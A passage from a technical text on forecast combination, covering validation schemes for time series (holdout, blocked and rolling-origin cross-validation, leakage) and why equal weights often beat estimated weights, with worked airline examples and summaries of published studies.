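For inverse-error and exponential weights, rescaling the remaining weights gives the same weights the rule would have produced without the missing model. For least squares it doesn't, because each weight depends on which other models are present. In the earlier example of four equally accurate models, the three with uncorrelated errors got 0.375 each, and the fourth, whose errors had a correlation of 0.4 with each of theirs, got −0.125. If one of the three goes missing, rescaling gives 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. The new optimal weights are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, so the fourth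 model's weight should be positive. If each model has an error variance of 100, the combined forecast has an error variance of 57 with the rescaled weights and 49 with the optimal ones. Equal weights give 51, so a forecaster who can't re-estimate the weights would do better to average the three remaining models.

Another option is to fill in the missing forecast with an estimate, as the ForecastComb software of Weiss and colleagues does by default. To exclude very poor forecasts, several of AutoGluon's ensembles drop any model whose loss is more than ten times the median loss across all models.

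A model with gaps in the validation block looks better than it is if it skipped the hard months. If Box-Jenkins had produced no forecasts for March and April 1953, its MSE for the year would have been 119 instead of 188. That 119 should be compared with exponential smoothing's MSE of 171 on the same ten months, rather than its 196 on all twelve. The forecaster should compare models only on periods that all of them forecast, or compare each model with a common benchmark over the periods it covered.

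### The airline forecasts, month by month

The table shows inverse-squared-error weights computed from the 1953 errors in two ways, from the previous month alone and from all earlier months of the year. Each forecast is made one month ahead, so January's errors are known in time for the February forecast. For March, the February errors of 6 and −10 give exponential smoothing a weight of 100/(36 + 100) = 0.74. The combined March error is then 0.74 × 18 + 0.26 × 24, or about 19.6.

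| Month | Weight on exponential smoothing, last month only | Combined error | Weight on exponential smoothing, all earlier months | Combined error | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.90 | 4.4 | 0.90 | 4.4 | −2 |
| March | 0.74 | 19.6 | 0.75 | 19.5 | 21 |
| April | 0.64 | 19.4 | 0.65 | 19.4 | 20 |
| May | 0.60 | −1.8 | 0.63 | −1.4 | −3 |
| June | 0.90 | −17.5 | 0.64 | −18.8 | −19.5 |
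| July | 0.63 | −11.3 | 0.64 | −11.7 | −7 |
| August | 0.15 | −0.7 | 0.54 | −7.7 | −7 |
| September | 0.02 | −11.0 | 0.50 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| October | 0.46 | −9.5 | 0.50 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| November | 0.55 | −12.0 | 0.50 | −12.0 | −12 |
| December | 0.50 | −10.0 | 0.50 | −10.0 | −10 |
| **MSE** | | **152** | | **163** | **164** |

Over the same eleven months, exponential smoothing alone had an MSE of 214 and Box-Jenkins alone had 204. Using whichever model had been more accurate the previous month gave an MSE of 184. The models tied in November, so the December forecast weighted them equally. This rule still used exponential smoothing in July, and the July error accounts for more than a quarter of its total squared error.

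The weights computed from all earlier months settled near one half by September, so they were almost equal. The weights computed from the last month alone kept changing and performed best. They changed immediately after July's reversal, and the combined error in August was less than 1.

How strongly the weights reacted to last month's error mattered less than whether they reacted at all. Weighting by the inverse of last month's absolute error gave an MSE of 154, and weighting by the inverse of its fourth power gave 156. Every scheme between equal weights and picking last month's most accurate forecast had a lower MSE than either extreme.

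The evidence is too weak to conclude that one month of errors is the right amount. The advantage of the last-month weights over equal weights averages 11 squared units per month, with a standard error of about 12 even if the months are treated as independent. Without March and June, equal weights do slightly better. The sample is also only eleven forecasts from one pair of models, for one series in one year, and a single reversal in July affected half of them.

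The result also depends on getting the figures promptly. If each month's mileage had come out a month late, the forecaster would have had to base March's weights on January's errors, April's on February's, and so on. The delay would have raised the MSE for March to December from 166 to 206, above the 179 for equal weights.

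## Why hold out the last observations instead of random ones?

The weights in the airline example all came from months before the one being forecast. In most of statistics and machine learning, people instead withhold observations at random. The standard method is K-fold cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the observations, divides them into K groups called folds, and withholds each fold in turn, fitting the model to the rest and scoring it on the withheld fold. With ten folds, every observation contributes to the score and each fit still uses 90% of the data. Withholding only the final 12 months of a ten-year series means scoring the models on just a tenth of the data.

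Random folds can mislead on a time series. The model is fitted to observations next to the held-out ones, which can leak information about them. The score also averages performance over the whole past, while the forecaster wants to know about the near future.

### Leakage

Successive observations in a time series are usually similar. If a forecaster withholds June but keeps May and July, a model can get close to June's value by interpolating, which it couldn't do in a real forecast because July's value wouldn't be known yet.

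For example, suppose a series moves up or down each month by an independent random amount with a variance of 1. One model repeats the last known value. Another joins the known values with straight lines and extends the last line to forecast. If the forecaster withholds single months at random, the line model estimates each one as the midpoint of its two neighbours, with an MSE of 0.5, while repeating the previous value has an MSE of 1. In a real forecast one month ahead, repeating the last value still has an MSE of 1, but extending the line has an MSE of 2. Weights proportional to the inverse of each model's MSE would give the line model 0.67 based on the random months and 0.33 based on real forecasts.

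Leakage changes these weights because the line model gains from having a neighbour on each side and the other model doesn't. The weights would stay the same if leakage made every model look better by the same proportion.

The developers of Stan compared the two kinds of validation on 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron, using a model that predicts each level from the previous four. The score was the log of the probability density that the model gave to the actual level, summed over 78 years, so higher is better. Leaving out one year at a time scored −88.7, and predicting each year only from earlier years scored −92.3, which makes the typical density per year about 5% higher for the first method. Some of this difference is not due to leakage, because leaving out one year always keeps 97 observations for the fit, while predicting from earlier years started with only 20.

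### Old conditions and new ones

The 1953 airline errors show the other problem on its own, because both models made every forecast using only earlier data, which rules out leakage. Suppose that at the end of the year a forecaster had set the weights using six of the twelve months, drawn at random. On average over such draws, each model's MSE would equal its MSE for the whole year. The whole-year MSEs give exponential smoothing an inverse-squared-error weight of 0.49, while those for the last six months give it a weight of 0.27.

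The better weight depends on whether Box-Jenkins kept its advantage in 1954. Holding out the last block assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past more than it resembles the series as a whole. If the models' relative accuracy is stable, the last block is no better a guide than the rest of the series, and the forecaster has used fewer forecast errors than were available.

### Other ways to split a series

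Several methods are designed to avoid leakage without giving up too much data. The table shows one round of each on a series of 100 observations, for a model that predicts each value from the previous five.

| Method | Observations in the fit | Observations in the score | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 90 from anywhere | The other 10 | 10 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 1–40 and 51–100 | 41–50 | 10 |
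| Blocked cross-validation with gaps | 1–35 and 56–100 | 41–50 | 10 |
| One final block | 1–70 | 71–100 | 1 |
| Repeated holdout | 14–73 | 74–83 | 10 |
| Rolling origin, growing window | 1–40 | 41–50 | 9 |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | 31–40 | 41–50 | 9 |

*Blocked cross-validation* skips the shuffling, so each fold is an unbroken stretch of the series, and only the observations near its ends have close neighbours in the fit. Adding *gaps* removes those neighbours too. In the example, dropping five observations on each side of the withheld block leaves 80 for the fit. A forecaster can also add gaps to random folds, but this removes many more observations. If ten withheld observations are scattered over the series, each with a gap of five on both sides, only about 30 of the 100 remain for the fit.

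Even with gaps, a model scored on observations 41 to 50 has also been fitted to observations from 56 onwards. The remaining methods fit the model only to observations that come before the ones they score it on. *One final block* is leave-last-out validation. *Repeated holdout* picks a random forecast origin, fits the model to the 60 observations before it and scores the model on the next 10, then repeats this from other random origins and averages the scores.

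*Rolling-origin evaluation* moves through the series in order. With a growing window, the forecaster fits the model to observations 1–10 and scores it on 11–20, then fits it to 1–20 and scores it on 21–30, and so on. With a sliding window, the forecaster drops the oldest block each time. This keeps outdated observations out of the fit, but in this example it leaves only ten observations for fitting. The early rounds of a growing window also have few observations, so some forecasters discard those rounds. Others leave a one-block gap between the observations used for fitting and those used for scoring.

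The leave-future-out validation that produced the Lake Huron score is a rolling origin that advances one observation at a time. It starts from 20 observations, the fewest that allow a sensible forecast, and the exact version fits the model 78 times. That is slow for the Bayesian models that Stan users fit, because each fit produces thousands of plausible parameter values instead of a single estimate. The developers of Stan therefore reuse an old fit. When a new observation arrives, they give more weight to the parameter values that predicted it well, and they refit only when a few values carry most of the weight. On Lake Huron this took two fits and gave a score of −92.4, close to the exact −92.3. For forecasts covering four years at a time the approximation was less accurate, with a score of −409.1 against an exact −405.5.

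Rolling-origin evaluation over the whole series prevents leakage from the future, but its score averages over most of the past (observations 11 to 100 in the example). A forecaster who also wants the weights to reflect recent conditions has to restrict the evaluation to the later origins.

### When random folds are valid

Bergmeir and Benítez point out in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* that holding out the end of a series doesn't make full use of the data. Bergmeir and various co-authors have argued that forecasters often accept this drawback for no benefit.

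The main theoretical result of *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) is that ordinary K-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated. These models predict each value from a fixed number of preceding values. A forecaster can rearrange the series into a table in which each row contains one value to predict and, say, the five values before it. The fit treats the rows as separate examples, so their order doesn't matter. When the errors are uncorrelated, the part of a withheld value that the model can't predict is unrelated to the corresponding part of its neighbours, so including the neighbours in the fit doesn't make the model's error on the withheld value misleadingly small.

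This condition fails if a model leaves out past values that matter. If each value depends on the previous three and the model uses only one, its errors are correlated and the neighbours become informative again. A model that uses five past values when three are enough still meets the condition. The forecaster can check the condition by testing the model's errors for correlation.

According to R-bloggers' *Cross validation for time series* (2016), the result applies to many machine learning forecasting methods, because they too predict from lagged values. It doesn't apply to either of the airline models, because neither predicts from a fixed number of past values alone. Pools commonly combine such models with machine-learned ones.

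Bergmeir and colleagues also simulated three kinds of stationary series, generating 1,000 of each kind with 200 values per series. Cross-validation estimated the models' errors more accurately than a single final block did, provided the models were correctly specified.

### Which methods estimate the error best

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, raise two objections to this evidence. The simulations compared cross-validation's average over several folds with the result from a single final block, which gave cross-validation an advantage unrelated to the order of the data. The series were also stationary and mostly artificial, while real series are often non-stationary.

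They therefore compared 11 methods on 62 real series, including water consumption, solar radiation, share prices and river flows. The series had between 949 and 3,000 observations, mostly hourly or daily. Each method used the first 70% of a series to estimate a model's error when forecasting one step ahead. They then refitted the model to that whole 70%, measured its actual error on the last 30%, and ranked the methods by how close their estimates were to the actual error. They differenced series with a trend, replacing the values with the changes between them. They then used a statistical test to class 31 of the series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary.

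On the 31 stationary series, random cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdout. On the 31 non-stationary series, single and repeated holdout were the best, and random cross-validation was among the worst. Over all 62 series, repeated holdout came first.

Cerqueira and colleagues also repeated the simulations with the three kinds of stationary series. A single final block generally did worse than cross-validation, as Bergmeir and colleagues had found, but methods that keep the time order and use several origins were competitive. No method was best on all three kinds. A rolling origin with a gap gave the best estimates on one kind, but on another the rolling-origin methods were the worst and blocked cross-validation with gaps was the best.

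On the real series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the holdout and rolling-origin methods tended to overestimate it. This pattern fits the explanation that random folds leak. Part of the overestimate probably comes from fitting the models to less data. For instance, the model tested on the single final block was fitted to 49% of the series, while the model whose error was being estimated was fitted to 70%.

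These results come from ranks, which show how often one method was closer than another but not by how much. They also mainly concern a single forecasting algorithm, though the researchers report similar conclusions with two others. The difference between stationary and non-stationary series is still the most direct evidence that order matters, because the same methods and algorithm gave opposite results on the two groups. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) still describes the arguments about how to split a series as controversial.

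### Which methods choose the best model

A forecaster who combines models cares more about how the models compare than about how large each model's error is. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how well validation methods choose between models, using 3,111 series and 50 autoregressive models built from 11 machine learning algorithms with different settings. Each validation method chose one model using the first 70% of a series. The researchers then compared the chosen model's error on the last 30% with that of the model that did best there.

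The table gives the typical (median) extra error from choosing with each method, as a percentage of the best model's error.

| Method | All 3,111 series | 371 series below 1,000 observations | 2,740 longer series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin, growing window | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| Blocked cross-validation with gaps | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| Random cross-validation | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
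| Rolling origin, sliding window | 0.34 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| One final block | 0.58 | 2.25 | 0.51 |

Random cross-validation did nearly as well as the best methods, and it ranked second in this table on the shorter series. But Cerqueira and colleagues point out that it had given the worst estimates of all in an extended version of the error-estimation study, with 174 series. They conclude that breaking the time order is generally not a problem when choosing among models, and that forecasters should avoid holding out a single final block unless the series is long.

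This counts against leave-last-out validation, which does what they advise against. But the table suggests that the problem is using only one origin, since a rolling origin with a growing window also keeps the time order and had the lowest loss over all the series. Repeated holdout, which applies the final-block method at ten random origins, cut the loss from 0.58% to 0.35%. A forecaster who wants to keep the time order can therefore avoid most of the loss by scoring the models from several origins.

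All the methods were bad at finding the best model, picking it between 7% and 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. Missing it typically added little error because many of the 50 models were nearly equally good. But results varied widely across series, and on some of them each method chose a model much less accurate than the best one.

The researchers also tried averaging each model's rank across the folds instead of its error, so that one terrible fold couldn't decide the result. This made little difference overall. On the shorter series, discarding the early rounds of a growing window did slightly better than keeping them when ranks were averaged, with a loss of 1.30% against 1.44%. With average errors, both versions had a loss of 1.39%.

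### Why a bad error estimate can give good weights

Cerqueira and colleagues use an invented example to explain the contrast between the two studies. In the example, the more accurate error estimates rank the models in the wrong order. The table gives similar figures for four models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True MSE | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| First method's estimate | 108 | 104 | 126 | 122 |
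| Second method's estimate | 70 | 77 | 84 | 91 |

The first method's estimates are off by 7 on average, and the second's by about 35. But the first method wrongly ranks B above A and D above C, while the second ranks them all correctly because it underestimates every MSE by the same 30%.

A shared 30% underestimate doesn't change inverse-squared-error weights, because they depend only on the ratios between the models' errors. Under this rule, the second method gives model A the correct weight, 0.28, and the first comes close with 0.26. But a forecaster who used the first method to pick a single model would have chosen B and had an MSE 10% higher than necessary. With exponential weights, a shared underestimate makes the weights more equal, because it shrinks the differences between the models' errors.

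Leakage therefore distorts the weights when it helps some models more than others. In the selection study, all 50 models were autoregressive and predicted from the same lagged values, so random folds probably helped them to a similar degree. In the earlier example, however, the straight-line model gained much more than its competitor. The small loss from random cross-validation in the selection study is therefore weak evidence that random folds are safe for a pool that mixes autoregressions with models that fit a smooth curve through time. Neither study estimated combination weights, so their results apply to weighting only by analogy.

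### Short series

The series in both studies are long by the standards of this subject. Nearly all the series in the selection study had at least 500 observations. In a series of 500, the first 70% is 350 observations, and the last 30% of those is 105. A company with five years of monthly sales has 60 observations and might hold out 12.

If a model's errors are independent and normally distributed, an MSE computed from 105 errors has a standard error of about 14% of its true value. With 12 errors, the standard error is about 41%. Comparisons between models are usually more precise than this because the models tend to make large errors in the same months, but these comparisons lose precision in the same way as the block shrinks. The 2.25% loss from using a single final block on series below 1,000 observations therefore probably understates the problem for a monthly series, which also has room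 for fewer forecast origins.

Barrow and Crone (2016), in *Cross-validation aggregation for combining autoregressive neural network forecasts*, used 111 monthly business series of a more typical length, 68 to 144 observations. They split each series into training and validation data many times, trained 50 small neural networks on each split, and averaged all the forecasts with equal weights. They used the validation data to stop training each network before it began to fit noise.

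On the short series, repeated random splits worked clearly better than keeping the same 14 observations for validation every time. The mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average month-to-month change in the earlier data, was 0.69 with random splits and 0.79 with the fixed validation set. On the long series, the average errors were close, at 1.55 and 1.52.

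The likely reason is that a fixed validation set reduces the training data. After setting aside 18 months for the final test, the shortest series had 50 observations left, and networks with a fixed validation set never trained on 14 of those. With random splits, every observation helped to train some of the networks. But random splitting failed when the folds became tiny. On the short series, K-fold splitting had an error of 0.69 with two folds and 1.01 with 30 folds, which contained only one or two observations each.

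This result is a weaker argument against leave-last-out weights than it appears, because the base models still learn from the held-out block in the final refit. Barrow and Crone also weighted every network equally, so they didn't need the validation data to identify which models were currently better.

Pooling many series is another way to make a short final block informative. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed six contests on Kaggle, an online platform for data science competitions. In all six, contestants successfully validated their models on a final block the same length as the forecast horizon. The top three entries in a contest to forecast grocery sales all did this. The horizon was only 16 days, but the roughly 210,000 series gave each model more than three million errors. But these errors all come from the same 16 days, so an unusual fortnight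 would affect them together. Random folds could also succeed. The seventh- and eighth-place entries in a contest to forecast restaurant visits used plain K-fold cross-validation.

### Fit, validation and test

However the forecaster chooses the validation data, the combination's score on those data will be too good, because the weights were set to suit them. A fair score needs a separate test block. With 100 monthly observations and blocks of 12, the procedure is:

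1. Fit the base models to observations 1–76.
2. Forecast the validation block, 77–88, and compute the weights from the errors.
3. Refit the base models to observations 1–88.
4. Forecast the test block, 89–100, combine the forecasts with the weights, and score the result.

For the real forecast of months 101 to 112, the forecaster moves everything forward by a year. The old test block becomes the validation block, and the forecaster fits the final base models to all 100 observations. The weights will differ from those in the test, so the test score measures how well the weighting procedure works rather than the quality of one particular set of weights.

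The size of the flattery depends on the number of weights and the length of the block. Suppose $m$ unbiased models have independent, normally distributed errors from month to month, and the best possible weights would achieve an MSE of $\sigma_*^2$. If the forecaster estimates weights that sum to one by least squares on $n$ validation errors, the combination's expected MSE on the validation block is

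$$\sigma_*^2\left(1-\frac{m-1}{n}\right),$$

and its expected MSE on new observations is

$$\sigma_*^2\left(1+\frac{m-1}{n-m}\right).$$

| Models | Validation errors per model | Best possible MSE | Expected MSE on the validation block | Expected MSE on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 100 | 92 | 110 |
| 5 | 12 | 100 | 67 | 157 |
| 5 | 105 | 100 | 96 | 104 |

With five models and 12 months, the forecaster would expect an MSE of 67 and get 157, even though nothing about the series has changed. The gap is smaller with inverse-error weights because they react less to each error. A structural break between the two blocks can widen the gap for any weighting rule.

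Comparing the least-squares weights with equal weights on the validation block is also misleading, because the same block was used to estimate them. Equal weights are among the options least squares can choose, so the weights it picks can never do worse than equal weights on that block. Doing better there is therefore no evidence that they will do better later. In the 1953 example, the least-squares weights beat equal weights in the first half of the year and did far worse in the second.

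Barrow and Crone report a similar reversal when choosing a single network. They trained 50 networks from different starting points, using the same fixed validation set. Averaging the networks' forecasts gave a scaled error of 0.72 on the validation data and 1.05 on the test data. Choosing the network with the lowest validation error gave 0.65 on the validation data and 1.15 on the test data, but the two approaches' average test ranks did not differ significantly. Both approaches had much higher errors on the test data than on the validation data, partly because the test included forecasts up to 12 months ahead.

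A forecaster must not use the test block to make any choice, including which weighting rule to adopt. For the 1953 data, weights based only on the previous month had the lowest MSE of the schemes in the monthly table. A forecaster who adopts that rule because of the table has used those months as validation data and needs new months to test it.

Kaggle guards against this with a fourth set of observations. Contestants fit their models to one part of the data and validate them on another. They can also submit forecasts for a hidden part, for which they see only an overall score on a public leaderboard. The final ranking uses data that nobody has seen. Bojer and Meldgaard were surprised at how little the contestants overfitted their validation blocks after so many rounds of adjustment, and suggest that contestants could tell from their leaderboard scores when they were overfitting. But Kaggle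 did not release the leaderboard data for refitting, so contestants had to make their final forecasts without the most recent observations.

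## Why do equal weights so often beat estimated weights?

Equal weights often do better than estimated weights on new data, even though only estimated weights take past accuracy into account. In 2004 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson combined forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries and found that the simple average was among the most accurate methods, along with others that hardly reacted to past errors. They called the repeated success of simple averages the *forecast combination puzzle*.

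Clemen had already asked in 1989 why the simple average worked so well, and the pattern has persisted. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in M4, a large forecasting contest held in 2018. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* (Clements and Vasnev, 2021) found the same pattern in forecasts of how much the Dow Jones share index fluctuates, where the simple average improved accuracy at every horizon.

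Most explanations start from estimation error. The weights depend on a limited number of past forecast errors, which partly reflect chance. The shorter the validation block, the more chance affects the weights.

### One held-out observation

With two models and a validation block of one month, some pair of non-negative weights fits the actual value exactly if it lies between the two forecasts. In July 1953 the airline models' errors were −24 and 10, so weights of 0.29 and 0.71 would have made the combined error zero. If both forecasts fall on the same side of the actual value, no such pair exists, and constrained least squares puts all the weight on the nearer forecast. In June the errors were −17 for exponential smoothing and −22 for the other model. Exponential smoothing would therefore have had all the weight in July, when it missed by 24 and the simple average missed by 7.

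Weights estimated from one month fit that month's noise. If a forecaster had estimated each month's weights this way from the month before, the MSE from February to December 1953 would have been 194, compared with 164 for equal weights. But this result depends entirely on July, without which the MSE would have been 156 for the one-month weights and 175 for equal weights.

We can't measure how much error this adds on average from one year of data, but we can calculate it for a simple case. Suppose the two models are equally accurate and have independent, normally distributed errors. Equal weights then give the lowest average error, and the table shows how much each rule adds to it when the rule has one held-out error per model.

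| Rule | Expected MSE above that of equal weights |
|---|---|
| Inverse error | 27% |
| Inverse squared error | 50% |
| Constrained least squares | 64% |
| All the weight on the nearer forecast | 100% |
| Least squares, negative weights allowed | No finite value |

The last rule has no finite expected MSE because two nearly identical errors can produce enormous weights of opposite sign.

### What a short block costs

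For inverse-squared-error weights, the cost has a simple formula for any length of block. It takes three steps.

First, Claeskens and colleagues show what a random weight does to a combination. If the weight $w$ is independent of the errors it will multiply, the combination's MSE is its MSE at the average weight plus

$$\text{var}(w)\,\times\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2).$$

If the models' errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the second factor is $2\sigma^2$ and equal weights have an MSE of $\sigma^2/2$.

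Second, we need the variance of the weight. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sums of the two models' squared errors over $v$ held-out months. The weight on the first model is

$$w=\frac{1/S_1}{1/S_1+1/S_2}=\frac{S_2}{S_1+S_2}.$$

Each sum, divided by $\sigma^2$, has a chi-squared distribution with $v$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $v$ squared standard normal variables. One such sum's share of the total of two follows a Beta($v/2$, $v/2$) distribution. The share lies between zero and one, and its distribution is symmetric around one half with variance $1/(4(v+1))$.

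Third, multiplying the two factors gives an extra MSE of $\sigma^2/(2(v+1))$. As a fraction of the MSE of equal weights, this is

$$\frac{1}{v+1}.$$

So estimating the weights, rather than using equal ones, raises the expected squared error by 50% with one held-out error per model, 20% with four and 8% with twelve. Even with twelve, the estimated weight typically differs from one half by about 0.14.

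Estimating the weights causes a smaller loss in accuracy when the two models' errors are positively correlated, as they usually are. The models then tend to have large errors in the same months, so their error totals stay closer to each other. Their forecasts are also closer together, so a wrong weight does less harm. At a correlation of 0.5, the loss falls to 15% when the weights are estimated from one held-out error, 6% from four and 2% from twelve.

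Autocorrelation works in the other direction. The formula treats each month's error as new information, but a model that is too high this month is often too high next month as well. If the correlation between successive errors is $\phi$ and fades geometrically, then over a long block $v$ errors are worth only about

$$v\,\frac{1-\phi^2}{1+\phi^2}$$

independent ones. Short blocks lose slightly less than this. The combined airline errors had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. With errors that persistent, twelve months are worth about seven, and the cost for two otherwise independent models rises from 8% to about 12%. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve months are worth only about two, and the cost is about a third. Forecasts made many months ahead are especially prone to this, because forecasts from successive origins miss the same surprises. Persistence can also help a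 little, since a model that has been closer recently may stay closer for the next month or two, which the formula ignores.

### What equal weights lose

So far the models have been equally accurate, which is the ideal case for equal weights. If one model has $r$ times the error variance of the other and the errors are independent, the MSE of equal weights exceeds the lowest possible MSE by a factor of

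$$\frac{(1+r)^2}{4r}.$$

If one model's error variance is twice the other's, equal weights give a combined error variance 12.5% above the optimum. If it is four times the other's, they give one 56% above. Estimated weights tend to favour the better model, but errors in estimating them still add to the variance. The table compares equal and estimated weights, again for independent normal errors.

| Weights | Equally accurate models | One has twice the error variance | One has four times the error variance |
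|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 12.5% | 56% |
| Inverse squared error, 1 held-out error | 50% | 58% | 81% |
| Inverse squared error, 4 held-out errors | 20% | 21% | 22% |
| Inverse squared error, 12 held-out errors | 8% | 7% | 6% |

*Expected MSE above the lowest possible*

With four held-out errors, estimated weights give a loss about a fifth above the optimum whatever the models' relative accuracy, while the loss from equal weights depends almost entirely on that relative accuracy. When one model has twice the error variance of the other, estimated weights need about seven held-out errors to match equal weights. When it has four times the variance, two are enough.

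Equal weights should therefore beat estimated weights when the models are about equally accurate and the held-out block is short. They should do much worse than estimated weights when one model is much less accurate than the others, unless the forecaster removes that model first.

### Why the possible gain is usually small

Estimation error can explain why equal weights win only if better weights would improve accuracy only slightly. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, examined this with forecasts of real GDP from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all answered in more than 40 of the same quarters. The optimal weights always beat the simple average on the data used to estimate them, by construction, but the simple average won on new data in about half of the groups.

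The forecasters had similar error variances, and every pair's errors were positively correlated, usually strongly. Elliott and Liao then worked out how badly averaging could do in such conditions, assuming that the variances were equal and that neither the correlations nor the optimal weights were negative.

For three forecasters, averaging does worst when two have uncorrelated errors and the third has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. If each has an error variance of 100, the best weights are one half, one half and zero, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 50. Equal weights give 55.6, or 11% more. Least squares has to estimate two weights to avoid that extra variance, and it needs about 20 held-out errors to do as well as equal weights.

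Part of every forecaster's error also comes from shocks that nobody could have foreseen. If these add 100 to everyone's error variance, averaging gives a variance of 155.6 and the best weights give 150. Averaging is now less than 4% worse, and least squares needs more than 50 errors, or over twelve years of quarterly data, to match it.

The best response in this worst case is to drop the third forecaster and average the other two. Elliott and Liao prove this in general under their assumptions. Whoever combines the forecasts still has to work out which forecaster to drop, but that is simpler than estimating every weight.

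Equal weights can also be exactly optimal when the models are less alike than this, provided every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. For example, equal weights are still the best choice for four equally accurate models that form two pairs, with an error correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between models from different pairs.

### Why ignoring correlations helps

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, ran simulations and re-examined one of Stock and Watson's studies, and attributed the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. They also supported the common advice to ignore the correlations between models' errors when estimating weights.

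When two models are equally accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the weights are estimated from twelve held-out errors, least-squares weights, which use the correlation, add 10% to the expected squared error of the best weights. Inverse-squared-error weights, which ignore the correlation, add 2%. Ignoring it does no harm here because the best weights for equally accurate models are equal. As the earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 12 showed, ignoring it greatly increases the error mainly when the correlation is very high and the models differ in accuracy.

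Claeskens and colleagues add that estimated weights can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts. With two forecasts, the bias equals the covariance between the first forecast's weight and the difference between the first forecast and the second. Suppose the first model gets a weight of 0.6 when its forecast is 10 above the second's, and 0.4 when it is 10 below. The combination then always gives the higher forecast more weight and is 1 too high on average. Such covariance can easily arise when the weights and the forecasts come from the same data. Holding out a block reduces this overlap, but refitting the models on that block restores some of it.

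Smith and Wallis also concluded that the simple average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example was too small to matter in practice. Part of the puzzle therefore concerns the ranking of two methods that perform almost equally well.

### Matching the best model or improving on it

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) accept in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that estimation error matters, but argue that forecasters often make it worse by pursuing the wrong goal. They distinguish two situations. In *combining for adaptation*, one model is about as good as any combination could be, and the forecaster only needs to identify it. In *combining for improvement*, the models have different weaknesses, and some combination is clearly better than any single model.

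Matching the best combination of models is harder than matching the best single model. With $K$ models and $T$ past forecasts, the unavoidable excess error in matching the best model scales as $\log(K)/T$. For the best combination, it scales as $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when $T$ is larger than $K^2$. With 10 models and 200 forecasts, the second expression is about 13 times the first, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the constants in both rates are unknown.

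Qian and colleagues simulated both situations with three main methods: the simple average; AFTER, a form of exponential weighting meant to match the best model; and unconstrained linear regression, meant to find the best combination.

In the first simulation, one model was correct and the other always forecast the historical average. AFTER did best overall. Regression did worse than AFTER throughout, and worse than the simple average when the series was hard to predict.

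In the second simulation, the outcome depended on two unrelated variables, and each model used only one of them. The simple average beat AFTER, because AFTER is designed to find the best model and the two were equally good. When the series was easy to predict, regression beat both. The ideal weight on each model was one, because each forecast contained a separate half of the predictable part and the two halves had to be added together, which is impossible with weights that must sum to one. When the series was hard to predict, regression again lost to the simple average.

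So a researcher could produce the puzzle or make it disappear by choosing which situation to simulate. A forecaster rarely knows which situation applies, so Qian and colleagues suggest using AFTER twice. The forecaster first computes the simple average, the AFTER combination and the regression combination, and then applies AFTER to these three as if they were base models. The weights can then move towards the simple average whenever it has been doing well.

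They tested this on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 1990, with 13 or 14 forecasters. The table gives each method's MSE relative to that of the simple average, averaged over horizons of one to four quarters.

| Method | Inflation | Real GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inverse squared error | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AFTER | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
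| Linear regression | 1.88 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| AFTER applied twice | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

Regression had to estimate a weight for each of the 13 or 14 forecasters, starting with only about 22 quarters of data, so its failure is what we would expect from estimation error. The double method kept AFTER's gain on inflation and avoided most of its loss on GDP growth. Inverse-squared-error weights did nearly as well and were never less accurate than the simple average in this table.

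Qian and colleagues also question whether the simple average is as robust as its reputation suggests. Most published comparisons use models that somebody has already screened, which removes the really bad ones that would spoil the average. In one of their simulations, AFTER's MSE was about 5% below the simple average's when they kept the best 80% of 20 candidate models, but the two were nearly equal when they kept only the best 10%. In another simulation, adding a useless or redundant model made the simple average worse and left AFTER almost unchanged. They also suspect publication bias, because a simple average that beats a sophisticated method makes a better story than one that loses.

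Structural breaks are another possible cause, since they can make old forecast errors a poor guide to the best weights. A shorter weighting window relies less on old errors, but it also increases the error in the estimated weights.

### Why tests rarely settle the matter

Even when one set of weights is clearly better, it can take years of forecasts to show it. Suppose two equally accurate models have independent errors with a variance of 100. Equal weights give an MSE of 50, and fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 58. The monthly difference in squared error averages 8, but its standard deviation is about 42. It takes about 108 months, or nine years, for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. The average difference is small because both combinations use the same base models, which makes their errors similar, and because MSE changes little near the best weights.

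Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the standard test is even weaker than this suggests. The test checks whether a benchmark, such as equal weights, is less accurate than a combination with estimated weights. They simulated a series that depended on its previous two values and combined two models that each used one of those values. They estimated the models and weights on the first half of the data and compared the forecasts on the second half.

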